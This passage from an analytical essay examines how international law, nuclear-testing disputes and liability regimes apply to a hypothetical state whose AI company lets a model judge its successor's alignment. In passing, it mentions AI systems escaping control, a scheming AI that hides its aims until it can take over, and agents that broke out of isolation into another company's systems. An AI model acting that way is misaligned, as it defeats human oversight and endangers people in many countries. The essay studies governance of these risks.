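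If the talks fail, State A may go ahead, though Article 9 requires it to take State B's interests into account. The International Law Commission explains that it did not want to make State A wait for agreement, because that would in effect give State B a veto. With a veto, an affected state could block a lawful project by negotiating in bad faith. State B's legal premise, that international law requires State A to give it a say, is therefore true at most in the sense that State A must inform State B and listen to its views.

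State B might not learn much, either. Article 14 lets State A withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. The Commission calls this a narrow exception, and State A would still have to provide as much as it could, such as a general description of the risk and the possible harm. But the details of how a leading AI system works and how its developer tests it are trade secrets, and arguably matters of national security too. State A could therefore give State B an accurate summary but withhold the information State B would need to check it.

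If the states can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, Article 19 lets either one call for a fact-finding commission with one member from each side and a neutral chair. The commission could examine whether the company's staff are unable to check the model's verdict. State A would have to consider the commission's report in good faith but wouldn't have to follow it.

### Whether the rules fit AI

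State A could accept this reading of the articles and still deny that they bind it. States have never turned them into a treaty, and the International Law Commission's official record of the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists none. The articles therefore bind State A only where they match customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The duty to prevent significant environmental harm is customary, and the Court treats risk assessment, notification and consultation as elements of it where appropriate. The case for treating details such as the six-month wait as customary is much weaker.

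The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this limit to exclude harm from monetary and economic policies. In the Commission's example, a weapons depot falls under the articles because it could blow up by accident, not because someone might use the weapons in a war.

State B is worried about what the AI will do, not about the computers and electricity used to train it. If the system escaped its developer's control and shut down State B's power grid, patients would die, and State B could compare this to an explosion at the depot. State A would reply that software moving through a network is nothing like smoke or flying metal. State B seems to have the stronger argument when the system acts by itself, because the danger then comes from the nature of the activity. Its case is weaker if State A's army uses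 the AI as a weapon, and it probably has no case over jobs lost to AI. The break-in at Hugging Face falls in between, since it forced a company to rebuild its machines but injured nobody.

The customary duty raises a similar problem, because the Court has usually described it as a duty to protect the environment. State B could instead rely on *Corfu Channel* (1949), which did not concern pollution. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It said that every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Relying on this obligation would avoid the argument about physical consequences, but State B would have to show that State A knew of the danger, and knowing that an AI might be misaligned is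 less definite than knowing that mines have been laid.

Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle under the 2001 articles. A state isn't responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but the test is what a properly informed observer would have known. State A therefore can't rely on its company's low estimate of the risk. Leading developers and researchers have warned publicly that advanced AI could escape human control, so State A would find it hard to call such a catastrophe unforeseeable.

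State B would find it harder to show what deference itself would cause. At Trail, recorders tracked the gas down the valley, and the arbitrators still rejected several claims for lack of proof. With AI, State B would be objecting before any injury, and would have to show that letting the model judge its successor is more dangerous than having tired and confused people do it. Governments that objected to fallout from nuclear tests had a similar difficulty. The climate opinion helps a little, because the Court accepted that a state may contribute to a risk even when its exact share can't be determined. State A therefore couldn't escape its duty just because State C was also building dangerous systems.

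But the Court set a strict standard for the climate partly because it considered the risk "indisputably established" by science. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI. A court that followed the climate opinion might agree that State A owed State B due diligence but have no accepted science for deciding how much care that required.

### Precaution and the right to life

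The precautionary principle is meant for dangers that scientists are still uncertain about. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to AI. They accept that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but say it is generally agreed that the risk isn't zero. They also find that existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, deal only with problems narrower than extinction. In their view, precaution has become a general principle of international law and now covers uncertain threats to humanity's existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states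 to protect people from threats to their lives as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states already have a duty, even without a new treaty, to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

If precaution is binding law, State A can't put off regulating its company until researchers agree on the odds. But whether it is binding is contested, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a debate about its exact legal content. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was customary law. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction. In *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant but refused to make Uruguay prove that its mills were safe. When Hungary cited uncertain ecological dangers to try to get out of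 a treaty with Slovakia to build dams on the Danube, the Court found the peril too vague.

State B may not need to show that precaution is a separate rule, because the International Court of Justice now counts precautionary measures, where necessary, among the things that due diligence can require. Precaution can therefore affect how careful State A has to be. State A could claim that staying ahead of a more reckless rival is itself a precaution. The Rio wording also covers only cost-effective measures, so the two states would again be arguing about what would be lost by delaying.

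The right to life raises a separate difficulty because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, and State B's citizens are in neither. The United Nations committee that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights said in 2018 that states should also make sure companies on their territory respect the right to life of people abroad, where the effects are direct and reasonably foreseeable. The committee's comments carry weight but aren't binding. Even if State A accepted this view, it could fulfil a duty to regulate by imposing strict rules on its company without consulting State B. Those rules might make State B's people safer, but they would have no say in the decision.

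### What changed after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, some 1,100 kilometres away, and the Swedes at first suspected a leak at their own plant. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after Sweden had asked about it.

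By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later. If an accident releases radiation that could matter to the safety of another country, the state where it happens must immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when. The negotiators had a starting point in the voluntary guidelines on such notices that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. The articles of 2001 could be the starting point after an accident with AI, because Article 17 already requires a state to notify others of an emergency without delay.

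State B has some reason to want a notification treaty on AI now, because Hugging Face had to discover the break-in by OpenAI's agents for itself. Both companies were American, but if something similar happened to State B's power companies, a treaty could get them a warning sooner, provided the developer had noticed the break-in.

A treaty like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents would do much less about a state's decision to let its own AI judge alignment than about an accident that followed. The convention covers accidents that have already happened, and it doesn't oblige a state to consult its neighbours before it builds or restarts a reactor. After Chernobyl, other reactors kept running and governments had time to negotiate. If a misaligned AI took control because its predecessor had wrongly approved it, other states might never get the chance to propose a better rule.

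## What the disputes over nuclear testing show

Unlike the Chernobyl accident, nuclear weapon tests were planned, and the governments that ran them knew that some of the radioactive dust would come down in other countries. People in those countries could object before the next test, as State B is objecting to State A's plan. Their protests helped bring about a treaty, and in 1973 two governments took France to the International Court of Justice.

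### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, tested a solid fuel that made the bomb much lighter than the first hydrogen bomb, exploded in 1952. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers predicted a yield of roughly five to six megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it added a great deal.

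The high yield was only part of the problem. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, point out that the designers had thought the yield could reach 15 megatons. Eleven days before the test, the designers told the test's leaders that safety planning should allow for their upper limit. Even at the predicted yield, the nearest inhabited atolls would have received fallout, because the cloud would still have been enormous. The wind forecast had been about right, although Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind. At midnight before the test, the commanders saw that the winds might carry fallout towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, but concluded that it wouldn't get that far.

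They had also decided not to move the islanders beforehand. The task force running the tests thought moving them was unnecessary, and the American military command in the Pacific thought it was politically undesirable. Fallout reached Rongelap within hours. Nobody had told the islanders how to protect themselves, but Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells on his own initiative. A destroyer and a seaplane took the islanders away two days after the explosion. Many of them felt sick, and over the following weeks some lost hair and developed burns. Doctors advised that they receive no more radiation for at least twelve years. The United States took them home after three years, when the radiation on Rongelap was about eight times the normal level for the Marshall Islands. In 1985 they left again because they feared for their health.

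The task force did not evacuate the roughly 400 people of Ailuk, another atoll, although it had two ships available. It expected them to receive a lifetime dose of somewhat under 20 roentgens, while its ordinary limit for its own staff was 3.9. Kunkle and Ristvet think the decision was arguably wrong, but they add that evacuating people through heavy surf is also dangerous. The decision fell short even of the standard in the Swiss shooting-range case, that a canton should protect its neighbours as well as it protects its own people.

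Bravo illustrates what can happen when the people who decide whether a precaution is worth taking are not the ones who will suffer without it. Humans made all of these judgments, so Bravo is not evidence that an AI would judge worse.

The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was fishing about 85 miles from the explosion. It was outside the zone that the United States had closed to shipping, but the main purpose of that zone was to stop other countries from learning the yields. The task force's search aircraft missed the boat, and its leaders learned of the crew's exposure from the press two weeks later. Strauss suggested that the boat was a "Red spy ship". The *Lucky Dragon*'s radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, and many people in Japan mourned him as a victim of the hydrogen bomb. American doctors blamed overtreatment, including more than 70 transfusions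 of blood and plasma. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for a weapons laboratory and a defence agency, give much more space to that view than to the Japanese one. Even if the American doctors were right, Kuboyama needed treatment only because the ash fell on his boat.

In January 1955 the United States gave Japan $2 million, without accepting legal liability. The Marshallese had no general settlement until 1986, when an agreement took effect under which the United States provided $150 million to settle all claims arising from the tests. The agreement also created a tribunal, which later awarded more than $2 billion, but claimants have never received most of it. The payments gave neither Japan nor the Marshallese any right to stop or delay another test.

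### The islanders' petition

The United States governed the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trust territory. The islanders were not foreigners in the same way as people in State B, but they had no vote in American elections. On 20 April 1954 their leaders wrote to the United Nations. Their letter, which the United States Mission to the United Nations forwarded as *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), praised the American administration as the most agreeable they could remember, but asked it to stop the tests at once.

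The petitioners also said what they wanted if the tests had to go on for the good of everyone in the world. They asked the United States to move people and their valuables to a safe distance first, teach islanders how to protect themselves, train their medical workers and set aside enough money for any homes and land they lost. They were particularly worried about land, which they called "the very life of the people". State B could write a similar letter, asking State A to drop its plan and listing the conditions it would want if State A went ahead. But listing conditions would let State A discuss them and ignore the main request.

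The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, the United Nations body that supervised trust territories. Gerig's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, a State Department official's account, describes what happened there. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal, but the council rejected its draft resolution, with seven members voting against it. The seven included Australia, New Zealand, France and the United States, which could vote on a complaint about its own conduct. The council instead adopted a draft by Belgium, France and Britain. The next day the Soviet Union proposed an amendment to the council's report that would have called the tests incompatible with trusteeship. It lost by 9 votes to 1, according to the council's minutes.

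The islanders petitioned again in March 1956, when they heard that another series of tests was coming. The United States kept testing in the Marshall Islands until August 1958 and carried out 67 tests there in all.

### How fallout contributed to a test ban

On 2 April 1954, a month after the Bravo test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" under which governments would stop testing while they negotiated on disarmament. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes outrage around the world and pressure for a ban. In Japan, where shoppers had become afraid to buy tuna, tens of millions of people signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

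Fallout also reached children in the testing states. Scientists found strontium-90 in American milk and in children's teeth. It is a radioactive product of the explosions that collects in bones. Governments that had been able to ignore fishermen and islanders now had worried parents among their own voters. In terms of the earlier calculation, the testing states were learning that their share of the loss was larger than they had thought. State B may also have allies inside State A, because people there would die in the same catastrophe.

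The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union began again in 1961 and the others followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Historians give several other reasons for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides into looking for something they could agree on. Both wanted to make it harder for other countries, especially China and West Germany, to acquire nuclear weapons. They had also learned to test underground, so they could give up the other kinds of test and still develop new weapons. They left underground tests out of the treaty because they couldn't agree on inspections to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

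It is hard to say how much the protests over fallout contributed to the treaty. It met the protesters' demands in part by banning the tests that spread most of the fallout. But other governments could also detect those tests most easily, so the same terms would have suited negotiators who cared only about catching cheating. The treaty did much more to protect outsiders from fallout than to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after signing it than before, all or nearly all of them underground.

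### Australia and New Zealand take France to court

France didn't sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It had been testing in Algeria, and that year it announced that it would move its tests to Polynesia. Its main site there was Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia's complaint to the International Court of Justice, *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1973), lists 29 atmospheric explosions at Mururoa and on a nearby island between 1966 and 1972. Australia protested repeatedly and says it got no reply for nine years, although the two governments did consult about safety precautions.

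In January 1973 a newly elected Australian government told France for the first time that its nuclear tests were unlawful. Ministers met in Paris in April. France refused to stop testing or to tell Australia the dates and expected size of the coming explosions. Australia then offered to delay suing if France gave reasonable notice, such as a month, before the next test. France refused that too, and on 9 May Australia and New Zealand each began a case against it.

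Australia claimed that everyone had a right to be free of atmospheric tests and that fallout interfered with the freedom of the seas. Its most relevant claim for State B was that fallout landing on Australia without its permission violated its sovereignty and its right to decide what happens on its territory, including whether its people are exposed to artificial radiation. On this view, a state doesn't have to prove that anyone fell ill, because the injury is that someone else made the decision.

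France replied that Australia's own radiation committee had reported every year from 1967 to 1972 that the fallout was no danger to health. If there was no damage, France said, it had broken no rule. The consent claim is meant to hold even without damage, but it may be too broad. Taken literally, it would forbid any country to let a trace of smoke drift over a border, whereas the Trail arbitrators had required an injury of serious consequence. It also conflicts with France's sovereignty, because France was exploding its bombs on its own territory. A defender of the claim could limit it to dangerous substances, or to those a state releases deliberately, but would then have to explain why consent matters only in those cases.

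France did not appear in court. It wrote that the Court clearly had no authority over the case, since France had excluded disputes about "activities connected with national defence" when it accepted the Court's authority in 1966. Australia relied mainly on a 1928 treaty, which France considered no longer in force.

On 22 June 1973, the judges of the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 for an interim order in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973). They said that until the final decision France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. At that stage they needed only to find that they appeared to have authority over the case and that irreparable damage could not be ruled out. They made a parallel order the same day, by the same vote, in *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973). France carried out another series of atmospheric tests that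 summer and one more in 1974.

During 1974 the French government began saying it would soon be able to test underground. In July the president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975. Australia's attorney-general complained in September that France had still given no binding promise. The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed, holding that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if it addresses nobody in particular and gets nothing in return. France was therefore legally bound to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. On 20 December the judges ruled, by 9 votes to 6, that Australia's claim left them nothing to decide. They ended New Zealand's case in the same way.

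The Court therefore never decided whether depositing fallout on another country without its consent is unlawful, or whether the exception for national defence protected France. State B can say that eight judges thought the claim worth protecting for eighteen months, but neither state can say that the Court accepted or rejected Australia's argument.

It is also uncertain whether the case made France stop. Judge Isaac Forster saw the move underground "simply as a technical step forward" that was due anyway, and the French statements attribute it to the stage the programme had reached. But the French government had told parliament in May 1973 that it would not change its plans, whatever other countries said. The lawsuit at least gave France a reason to announce the end of the tests publicly, and the Court then ruled that the announcement was binding.

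The French judge, André Gros, wrote that Australia had for ten years called the tests unwelcome but not unlawful, and that a change of government was no reason to start treating them as unlawful. The majority did not rely on this argument, but State B would still do well to state its legal objection in its first letter.

### New Zealand tries again

The 1974 judgments allowed each country to return to the Court if the basis of its judgment was affected. According to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*, France agreed in May 1995 to exercise "utmost restraint" in nuclear testing. The next month President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests at the Pacific sites. New Zealand returned to the Court in August, arguing that these tests could also contaminate the sea and that France had to assess their effects first. In September the judges dismissed the request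 by 12 votes to 3, reasoning that the 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests, so underground tests could not affect its basis. France carried out six tests and ended its programme in January 1996, again without a ruling on whether the tests were lawful.

A promise of this kind covers only what the promising state actually said. If State A promised that its company would not let its current model approve the successor, the company could still have another model approve it. State B would need a promise that covered any AI judgment of alignment that people could not check independently.

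### How State A's case differs

Australia's scientists could collect fallout in Australia and trace it to Mururoa, and the interim order protected only Australia's claim about fallout on its territory. When State A's company starts to rely on its AI's verdicts, nothing will enter State B as a result. The company's products may already run in State B's hospitals, but State B let them in. This weakens State B's legal claim considerably, because a right to decide what happens on one's own territory is difficult to invoke before anything has happened there.

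The danger to State B, however, is larger than the danger to Australia was. If State B has 20 million people, a 0.5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 100,000 expected deaths there, while Australia's own experts had found no danger to health from the French fallout. The lack of any measurable effect beforehand is also little reassurance. The day before the Bravo test in 1954, no fallout from it had reached Rongelap, and the danger to the islanders was only a probability, which the people in charge had underestimated. But State A can argue that its AI might bring people in State B new medicines. France could not make a similar argument to Australia, because Australians could expect little or no benefit from French bombs.

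A hydrogen bomb test in the open air is impossible to hide. France wouldn't tell Australia the dates, but it announced zones for ships and aircraft to avoid during each year's tests, so other governments knew roughly when to expect them. If France had broken its promise, Australian instruments would have detected the fallout. But a company can hand its alignment judgment to an AI in an afternoon, and nobody abroad would see any difference. State B could therefore get a promise from State A but have no way to check that it was being kept. This makes an agreement harder to reach and enforce, as negotiators found with underground tests in 1963. It also gives State B a better reason than Australia had to insist on information and inspections.

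France could stop the fallout and keep its weapons programme by testing underground. State A's company has a similar alternative if its staff could check the successor given more time. In that case, State B's request is modest and hard to justify refusing. If no amount of time would be enough, State B would be asking for a much larger sacrifice than Australia asked of France. Isolating the successor during its tests looks more like testing underground, but isolation can fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate broke into Hugging Face.

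A developer with a rival also has more to lose by switching to the substitute. France did not fall behind when it moved its nuclear tests underground, because the leading nuclear powers had already done so. But State A's company might lose its lead by switching, unless State C's developer had to slow down too.

France exploded its own bombs, so its responsibility for them was not in question. State A would be answerable for a private company mainly through its duty of due diligence, which gives it more room to argue that it has done enough. The difference also affects promises. The French statements were binding because they came from the president and his ministers, who could speak for France. If the head of State A's company promised never to rely on an AI's verdict that people can't check, that would create no obligation for State A under international law, and the next head of the company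 could drop the promise. State B should try to get the promise from State A's government, in public and in specific terms.

State A will probably say that its lead in AI is a matter of national security, as France said of its tests. Its case may be weaker than France's, since a company that skips its own checks to release a product sooner is not obviously contributing to national security. The case would be stronger if State A's armed forces depended on the company's models or if State C were hostile. Even then, needing a strong AI does not mean needing one that nobody has checked, and armed forces have their own reasons not to rely on a system that might turn against them.

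An appeal to security can still succeed even if it is wrong. France used this argument to justify staying away from the Court, and in January 1974, during the case, it withdrew from the 1928 treaty. State A could likewise keep the details of its plan secret and refuse to let any court examine it. State B would then have to persuade State A's government and voters, as opponents of atmospheric testing had to persuade people in the testing countries.

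## Could people abroad be compensated?

If State A won't drop its plan, it could still offer compensation. The payments made after the Trail smelter's smoke and Castle Bravo's fallout covered damage already done, and State A could promise State B the same kind of payment. It could also pay State B's people in advance for bearing the risk, whether or not harm followed. State A will probably prefer a promise to pay after harm, because it costs nothing if the AI turns out to be aligned. State B has good reason not to, because the promise would be worth least if the disaster it most fears happened.

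### Harm that nobody could pay for

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, calls harm "practically non-compensable" if the victims couldn't bring a lawsuit or couldn't collect the money. Extinction is the clearest case, since nobody would be left to pay or receive damages. A smaller catastrophe could still leave State A without working courts. Even much less severe harm could result in damages greater than a company and its insurers can pay. Weil believes insurance policies stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

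Suppose State A's developer is worth $1 trillion and a failure would do $100 trillion of damage. That is equivalent to ten million deaths at $10 million a life, which is far short of extinction. Even if a court ordered the company to pay in full, its owners would lose only $1 trillion, and the victims would go without the other $99 trillion. The owners therefore have a financial reason to count only 1% of the damage. With a 0.5% chance of failure, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $5 billion. A $50 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worth buying for the world as a whole, but it would cost the owners ten times their expected loss. They would also gain nothing from a precaution that cut the damage from $100 trillion to $2 trillion, because either sum would bankrupt the company.

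Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment proof". A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't cover. It is modelled on the associations that protect customers when an American insurer fails. Five companies worth $1 trillion each could pay only 5% of the example's $100 trillion in damage, but joint liability might still change how they behave, since each would have a reason to object if a rival let an AI judge alignment.

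### Charging for near misses

Weil would use lawsuits over smaller accidents to make companies pay for the catastrophes they risk. Ordinary damages repay the victim's loss, but courts sometimes add punitive damages, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use these to charge a company for the larger disaster that might have happened. In his example, an AI system does some harm that a court can deal with, but apparently could have done far worse. The company had run a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of wiping out humanity. Those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, which at $10 million each come to $81 billion.

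The award would have to be larger if the small accident was unlikely. If the company had a 1 in 10 chance of facing such a lawsuit, it would pay on average only a tenth of any award, so the jury would need to set the award at $810 billion to make the company take the whole risk into account.

Weil says the award should depend on how much uninsurable risk the company created and how much the precautions against the small accident would have reduced the chance of the large one. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and damages another company's computers. Better isolation would have prevented that and might also contain a more dangerous system, so a large award makes sense. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct the advice without making an AI takeover any less likely, so there is little case for adding to the award.

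However, a company facing such awards will look for the cheapest way to avoid small accidents. It might train its models not to make the particular mistakes that lead to lawsuits, without changing their underlying aims. This would stop the accidents but also remove the warnings they had provided. Weil's condition should discourage this, but only if juries can tell which precautions reduce which danger, and AI researchers often can't tell.

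A scheming AI may cause no small accidents before it is strong enough to take over, so there would be no lawsuit in which a court could charge for the risk. Weil's remedy would therefore probably do more to prevent harm from careless agents like those that broke into Hugging Face than from a judge that deliberately approves a dangerous successor.

It also can't cover the larger risks. A 0.5% chance of extinction amounts to 40 million expected deaths, or $400 trillion. Even if a small accident were certain to happen first, a company worth $1 trillion could pay in full only for a risk of extinction below about 1 in 80,000. Above that, fear of bankruptcy would still encourage some care, but the company would have no financial reason to prefer a risk of 1 in 10,000 to one of 1 in 200.

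Weil argues that juries' punitive awards need only follow the risk roughly, without consistently running too high or too low, because what matters is how much a company expects to pay. But he told AXRP that American law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits them in proportion to the victim's own loss. A legislature might find it easier to make developers buy insurance before they train or deploy a powerful system, so that they would have to persuade an insurer as well as themselves. Neither measure would compensate State B's people for the risk. Punitive damages go to whoever suffered the small accident, who might well live in State A.

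### Falling satellites and reactor accidents

Governments have already agreed on how to compensate for some kinds of cross-border damage. Under the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972), a launching state must pay for any damage its spacecraft does on the ground, however careful it was. A state counts as a launching state if the launch took place on its territory, even if it didn't carry out the launch. The convention sets no upper limit on the payment. It is meant to benefit foreigners and excludes the launching state's own nationals.

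A similar treaty on AI would suit State B well. Under it, State A couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had regulated its company with due diligence, and State B's government could bring the claim without going through State A's courts first.

Canada used the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over its territory on 24 January 1978. The reactor's designers had meant it to burn up completely, but radioactive debris landed in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canada complained in its statement of claim that the Soviet Union had given no warning and had taken months to answer urgent questions about the reactor (reprinted in Government of Canada, *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981).

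Canada spent nearly C$14 million on finding and removing the debris but claimed only C$6,041,174.70. It left out interest and whatever it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal. In April 1981, more than three years after the debris fell, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly accepting liability. Canada recovered about a fifth of what it had spent, under a treaty that required compensation to restore it to its earlier condition. It could have asked for a claims commission, but a commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

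Cosmos 954 had been in orbit for four months and could have come down somewhere else. Only a state that suffers damage can claim under the convention, so the other countries the satellite passed over received nothing for being put at risk. Canada argued that the intrusion alone violated its sovereignty, much as Australia had argued about French fallout, but Canada and the Soviet Union settled the claim without resolving that argument.

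The treaties on nuclear power do more to ensure that there is money to collect. The Paris Convention of 1960 makes a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and requires it to carry insurance or other financial security. Under terms that took effect in 2022, operators are liable for at least €700 million, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The supplementary Brussels Convention adds up to €500 million from the state where the reactor stands and up to €300 million from all its members together. The total of €1.5 billion would cover fewer than 200 deaths at the value American regulators place on a life, although a country may choose to offer more.

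People in a country with no reactors can now claim under the Paris Convention even if their government never joined it. State B is in roughly that position with AI. However, claimants would generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, and the public money under the Brussels Convention goes only to people in its member states. Governments agreed on these terms in 2004 but took 18 years to bring them into force, partly because insurers had doubts about covering some kinds of damage.

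Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers what AI law could borrow from such arrangements. Liability without fault looks promising, because victims will seldom be able to show what went wrong inside a model. Shared funds also look promising, as do rules that make a single party responsible for paying. Tran also describes the scheme that the World Health Organization and others set up for people injured by Covid vaccines, which paid without proof of fault and reached countries whose courts barely functioned.

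These arrangements don't carry over easily to AI. A reactor has one operator, usually a large one, but an AI product may pass through several companies before it harms anyone, and the last of them may be a start-up in a poor country. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Tran doubts that rivals such as the United States and China would share the cost of each other's failures. He sets out these trade-offs without recommending a particular scheme.

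State A's plan is a simpler case in one respect. If the company relies on its AI's verdict and the successor then escapes from the company's own computers, nobody has to trace the harm through other firms.

Tran's warning about public money still applies fully. Vaccines benefit everyone, but a government that underwrites an AI company may leave the company with the profits and taxpayers with the losses. Such a guarantee can also encourage the dangerous activity it covers. American companies were reluctant to invest in nuclear power until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. State B should be wary of any treaty that limits what State A's company could owe, since a company that knows its losses are limited may take more risks. State B would be better off with an unlimited guarantee from State A's government. State A's taxpayers would then stand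 to lose from the company's decision, and might ask how the company checks its models.

### Suing State A's developer from abroad

Without a treaty, victims in State B would have to sue the company themselves. Under the ordinary American rule of negligence, they would need to show that it had not taken reasonable care. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. But if every leading developer relied on an AI to judge alignment, a company that did the same could argue in its defense that it had followed normal practice.

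Strict liability would remove that defence, because the company would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that the law has always treated risks of this kind as abnormally dangerous, and that the public can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

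The institute also offers American states a model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It covers harms such as at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying its model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Showing that it had sincerely believed its AI's verdict on the successor wouldn't help State A's company either.

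Under the bill, anyone who suffers catastrophic harm may sue if the model was available in the state or someone used it from there, so victims abroad may be able to sue. But no state has to adopt the bill, and it doesn't require developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund. It would make a company more likely to lose in court without increasing the amount it could pay.

Where victims sue can matter as much as which rule applies. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. Families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district sued OpenAI in California, where it is headquartered. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting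 lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI argued the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records were there and the province had a far greater interest in them.

The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also said that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could let some families recover little more than funeral costs. OpenAI then asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds, including that it had no duty to warn the police and that the right to free speech protects conversations with its chatbot (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The suits were still before the California court in early December. The judge had just ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of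 Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in Ontario, the company asked for the case to be heard in an American court. In November Ontario's appeal court let the case continue in Ontario, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). State B's courts might similarly agree to hear a case against State A's developer. But if the developer kept its money in State A, the victims would probably need State A's courts to enforce the judgment.

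A family that won its lawsuit might still receive too little. Weil points out that American damages for a death leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. A company's owners therefore have a financial reason to count less than the full harm, even for accidents the company can afford.

### Paying people for the risk itself

If compensation is paid in advance, people can collect it whatever happens later. Paying in advance would also answer Nozick's complaint that people get nothing for their fear if the harm never comes, because people in State B would keep the money even if the AI turned out to be aligned. State A could offer them a share of the company's profits, access to its AI, or the proceeds of a levy that rose with the risk.

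Sharing the profits would pay outsiders and also change State A's incentives. In the earlier worked example, where State A expected 40% of the gain, a risk of 0.08% was good for the world overall but bad for people outside State A. If State A gave away enough to reduce its share to 23%, outsiders would just break even at that risk and State A would still come out ahead. Because State A would have less to gain, the highest risk it would accept would also fall, from about 1% to under 0.6%.

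At a risk of 0.5%, outsiders would be worse off even if State A gave them the entire gain. They face an expected loss of about 38 million lives, while the whole expected gain is worth only about 8 million lives. Profits are also easy to hide, since a company can spend whatever it earns on more computers and report that it has nothing to share.

Giving State B access to the AI might cost State A less than paying cash and be worth more to State B, particularly if the AI brought new medicines decades sooner. But a misaligned model could do more damage in State B if hospitals and power companies there relied on it. State A could also threaten to withdraw access whenever State B objected to something, which it could not do with money it had already paid.

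A levy would require putting a price on the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person who faces a 0.5% chance of death should receive $50,000. If State B has 20 million people and a failure would kill all of them, the payments would be as follows.

| Chance that everyone dies | Payment per person | Payment to State B | Payment to everyone outside State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $1 trillion | $384 trillion |
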